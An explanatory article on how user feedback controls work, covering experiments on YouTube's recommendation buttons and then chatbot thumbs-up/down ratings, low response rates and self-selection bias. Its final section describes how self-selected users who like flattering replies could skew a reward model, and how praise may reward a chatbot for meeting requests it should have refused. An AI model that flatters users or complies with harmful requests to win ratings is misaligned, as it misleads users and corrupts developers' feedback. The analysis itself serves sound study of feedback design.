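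Mozilla gave one group a button that did nothing, which provided a good comparison. People in that group also marked videos they didn't want, so Mozilla could see how often similar videos came back when pressing the button had no effect. However, people in every group could still use YouTube's own buttons, which probably made the groups more alike.

Mozilla paired each rejected video with the videos YouTube recommended afterwards, and counted a pair as a "bad recommendation" if the two videos were too similar. For example, if someone rejected a list of scary film endings, a list of scary film openings would count but a cookery video would not. Research assistants judged 44,434 pairs, and a model trained on their judgements estimated the rest.

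| Message sent to YouTube | Bad recommendations among the judged pairs | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (comparison group) | 39% | |
| Dislike | 35% | 12% |
| Not interested | 35% | 11% |
| Remove from watch history | 28% | 29% |
| Don't recommend channel | 22% | 43% |

The rates in the middle column come from Tubefilter (2022), which wrongly describes the 39% as a share of participants. These rates are much higher than the ones people experienced, because the assistants mostly judged pairs chosen to cover a wide range of predicted similarity. Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* estimates that about 2.3% of all pairs in the comparison group were bad.

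This selection also affects the reductions. For 2.3% of all pairs to become 39% of the judged ones, the sample must have included bad pairs at about 27 times the rate of other pairs. If that was true in every group, the 22% for "don't recommend channel" corresponds to about 1% of all pairs, and the control prevented about 55% of bad recommendations instead of 43%. This rough calculation suggests that Mozilla may have been too pessimistic in concluding that even the best control prevents less than half of bad recommendations.

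### A test with simulated viewers

Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023), in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, found that a different control was most effective. They wrote programs to simulate viewers. Each program played 40 videos on one topic, such as right-wing politics or criticism of religion, then used a single control up to 40 times to try to remove that topic from its recommendations. On average, "not interested" cut the topic's share of homepage recommendations by 88%, compared with 49% for "don't recommend channel", which removed the rejected channels but not similar ones.

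Each combination of topic and control had only five simulated viewers, and the researchers checked ten homepage recommendations for each, so the exact ranking may be partly due to luck. Repetition could also explain why "not interested" worked so much better than in Mozilla's experiment. The simulated viewers kept pressing the same button and watched nothing that might counteract it, whereas a volunteer could press it once and then watch a similar video.

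Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 American adults. About 44% of YouTube users didn't know that the "not interested" button existed, and about 65% didn't know about "don't recommend channel". People who had used the buttons rated "don't recommend channel" as more effective (4.1 out of 5) than "not interested" (3.4). This may be because it is much easier to notice that a channel has gone than that a topic has become less common.

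### Why a real effect can go unseen

Suppose 10 in every 100 recommendations are unwanted and a control cuts this to 9, which is close to the reductions in the table for "dislike" and "not interested". Someone who sees 50 recommendations a day would get an average of 35 unwanted ones in the week before using the control and 31 or 32 in the week after. But the weekly count would typically vary by five or six through chance. If the recommendations are independent, there is about a 30% chance that the second week will contain more unwanted videos than the first, even though the control works.

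To have an 80% chance of detecting the reduction, this person would have to count about 13,500 recommendations before using the control and another 13,500 afterwards. Each count would take about nine months.

Even a large effect is easy to miss when unwanted videos are rare. At a rate of 2.3%, the same person would see about eight videos a week that resembled the rejected one. If a control halved that number, the person would still have about a 15% chance of seeing no improvement from one week to the next.

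Conversely, a viewer may credit a button with a change that would have happened anyway. Mozilla found that similar videos became less common over time in general.

### What users said about control

Mozilla's *‘Nothing changed’* reports a survey of 2,757 people who had downloaded the extension. Of those who had used YouTube's controls, 39.3% said their recommendations hadn't changed at all, 27.6% said they had changed, and 23.0% described mixed results. In the mixed group, the most common complaint was that unwanted videos went away and then came back. Some people found it tiring to keep correcting their recommendations, and one called it "an ongoing battle". Others avoided videos that interested them because they feared getting too many similar ones.

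Many people expressed frustration, but Mozilla's survey asked whether they felt they had "meaningful control", not how frustrated they were. Mozilla also acknowledges that people who install a tool for reporting bad recommendations don't represent all YouTube users. Mozilla invited people to take the survey when they downloaded the extension, so most were probably describing earlier experiences. Their answers therefore can't show which of the tested controls was the most frustrating.

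Mozilla's data doesn't support two claims in its summary: that people feel the controls don't change their recommendations at all, and that "they're right." Fewer than half of users said that nothing had changed, and the experiment found that every control had at least a small effect.

A YouTube spokeswoman told Gizmodo that the controls "do not filter out entire topics or viewpoints", because doing so could create echo chambers. The company also argued that the controls apply only to a particular video or channel, according to TechRadar's *Study suggests YouTube's dislike button isn't doing what you want*. This is a fair objection to counting every similar recommendation as a failure, since a person who rejects one dull horror list may still want others. Mozilla accepted that one press might not justify hiding a whole topic. But people can easily misunderstand the buttons. A viewer who thinks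 "not interested" refers to a topic will assume the button is broken if YouTube applies it only to one video.

### Changes to the controls since 2022

YouTube's *Manage your recommendations & search results* still lists all four controls. But in June 2026 the company removed the dislike button from Shorts, its short vertical videos, according to Dent's *YouTube Shorts nixes 'dislikes' and lets you double the playback speed* (2026). YouTube explained that a dislike could mean anything from bad sound to a difference in taste. According to Republic World's *YouTube Just Quietly Buried the Dislike Button on Shorts*, viewers must now open a menu to choose "not interested" or "don't recommend this channel", and can give a reason if they choose "not interested". Longer videos keep the dislike button.

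These options are clearer than a dislike but take more effort, so fewer people may use them. In Mozilla's experiment, people with the one-click "Stop Recommending" button gave about 80 pieces of feedback per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 for people who had only YouTube's own controls. This difference wasn't statistically significant because a few people gave so much feedback. Among people who gave feedback at most 50 times, the rates were 50 and 23, and the difference was significant.

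YouTube is also testing a "custom feed" in the United States. People type a description of what they want to watch and see the results immediately, but only in a separate feed. They still can't block a topic or keyword on the normal homepage, according to Creator Handbook. Both experiments on the controls used data from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show how strongly YouTube's current software responds when someone uses them.

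### What a press does in a chatbot

Pressing thumbs-up or thumbs-down in a chatbot normally doesn't change the model during the conversation. The software stores the rating, and the developer may later use it to train a new version or look for common faults, or may not use it at all. A version trained on the rating may arrive weeks or months later, and the user can't tell whether that rating contributed to any improvement.

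If someone types "I meant the 2019 figures", the model can use that correction in its next reply, even if the developer never trains on it. Pressing a feedback button or choosing between two replies doesn't immediately change the model, so people who want a better answer have more reason to type a correction.

### How often people give feedback

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied 372 software developers who used a coding chatbot at Google. Over nine weeks, the developers pressed the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button on only about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. The researchers attribute this to developers not wanting to interrupt their work, but they didn't ask them why.

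The developers' typed messages contained far more reactions. A language model classified about 7% of turns as negative and 1% as positive. The researchers checked a sample and agreed with 85% of the negative labels and 69% of the positive ones. They agreed with only 75% of the neutral labels, and since the model labelled most turns neutral, it probably missed many reactions.

Typed feedback is also uncommon elsewhere. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of about a million ChatGPT conversations, fewer than 4% of which contained feedback. Some of that feedback was as vague as "wrong".

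Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 regular chatbot users and identified four barriers to good feedback, which they call common ground, verifiability, communication and informativeness. For instance, someone who can't check a summary of a contract has little basis for rating it, and someone who dislikes a generated picture may struggle to explain what should change.

The researchers then built FeedbackGPT, a chatbot interface with six features meant to reduce these barriers. Twenty people used both FeedbackGPT and ChatGPT, and gave more frequent and better feedback with FeedbackGPT. The six features appeared together, so the comparison can't show which helped. People in a study may also tolerate requests for feedback that they would ignore at home.

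Response rates can be much higher when people have agreed to give feedback as part of their work. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (2026) reports a small trial in which participants were expected to submit feedback after each completed analysis. They did so 96 times over 111 conversations. Developers of public chatbots can't expect this from ordinary users, but they could make a thumbs-down more useful to those users by having the chatbot ask what was wrong and immediately write a new reply.

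### How self-selection affects the data

People who choose to give feedback may differ from those who don't. Even in Mozilla's experiment, where people installed the extension voluntarily, only about a third of those with the "Stop Recommending" button ever used it.

Satisfied users often leave without giving feedback. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, and explains that people often end a conversation once they are satisfied. At Google, about a third of developers' conversations with a chatbot contained only one message from the developer, so the developer never reacted to the answer in a later message. Very dissatisfied users may also stop using a product. Nam and colleagues found that developers who wrote more negative messages were slightly less likely to use the chatbot again.

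Suppose that 900 of an AI system's 1,000 users are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied users press thumbs-up and 10% of the others press thumbs-down, the developer receives nine positive and ten negative ratings, even though 90% of users are satisfied.

If a new version satisfied 950 users, the negative share would fall from 53% to about 34%. But if a larger thumbs-up button led 2% of satisfied users to press it instead of 1%, the negative share would fall to 36% without any improvement in the system. A developer who changes the buttons and the model at the same time can't tell which caused the better ratings.

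Self-selection can also affect what a reward model learns. If 20% of users like flattering replies and press the feedback buttons five times as often as everyone else, they will provide 56% of the feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that, in two public collections of chatbot conversations, prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some of the praise may therefore have come from users pleased that the chatbot had met a request it should have refused.

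A developer can limit how much feedback counts from each person, or give more weight to groups that respond less often. Liu and colleagues weighted their YouTube survey this second way, by age and gender. But weighting can't correct for things the developer doesn't know, such as how annoyed someone was before pressing the button.

Asking randomly chosen users at random moments would give a more representative sample. Side-by-side choices suit this well because the software decides when to ask. People may still ignore the question, or click either reply just to continue, so the developer should record how often people answer and how quickly.
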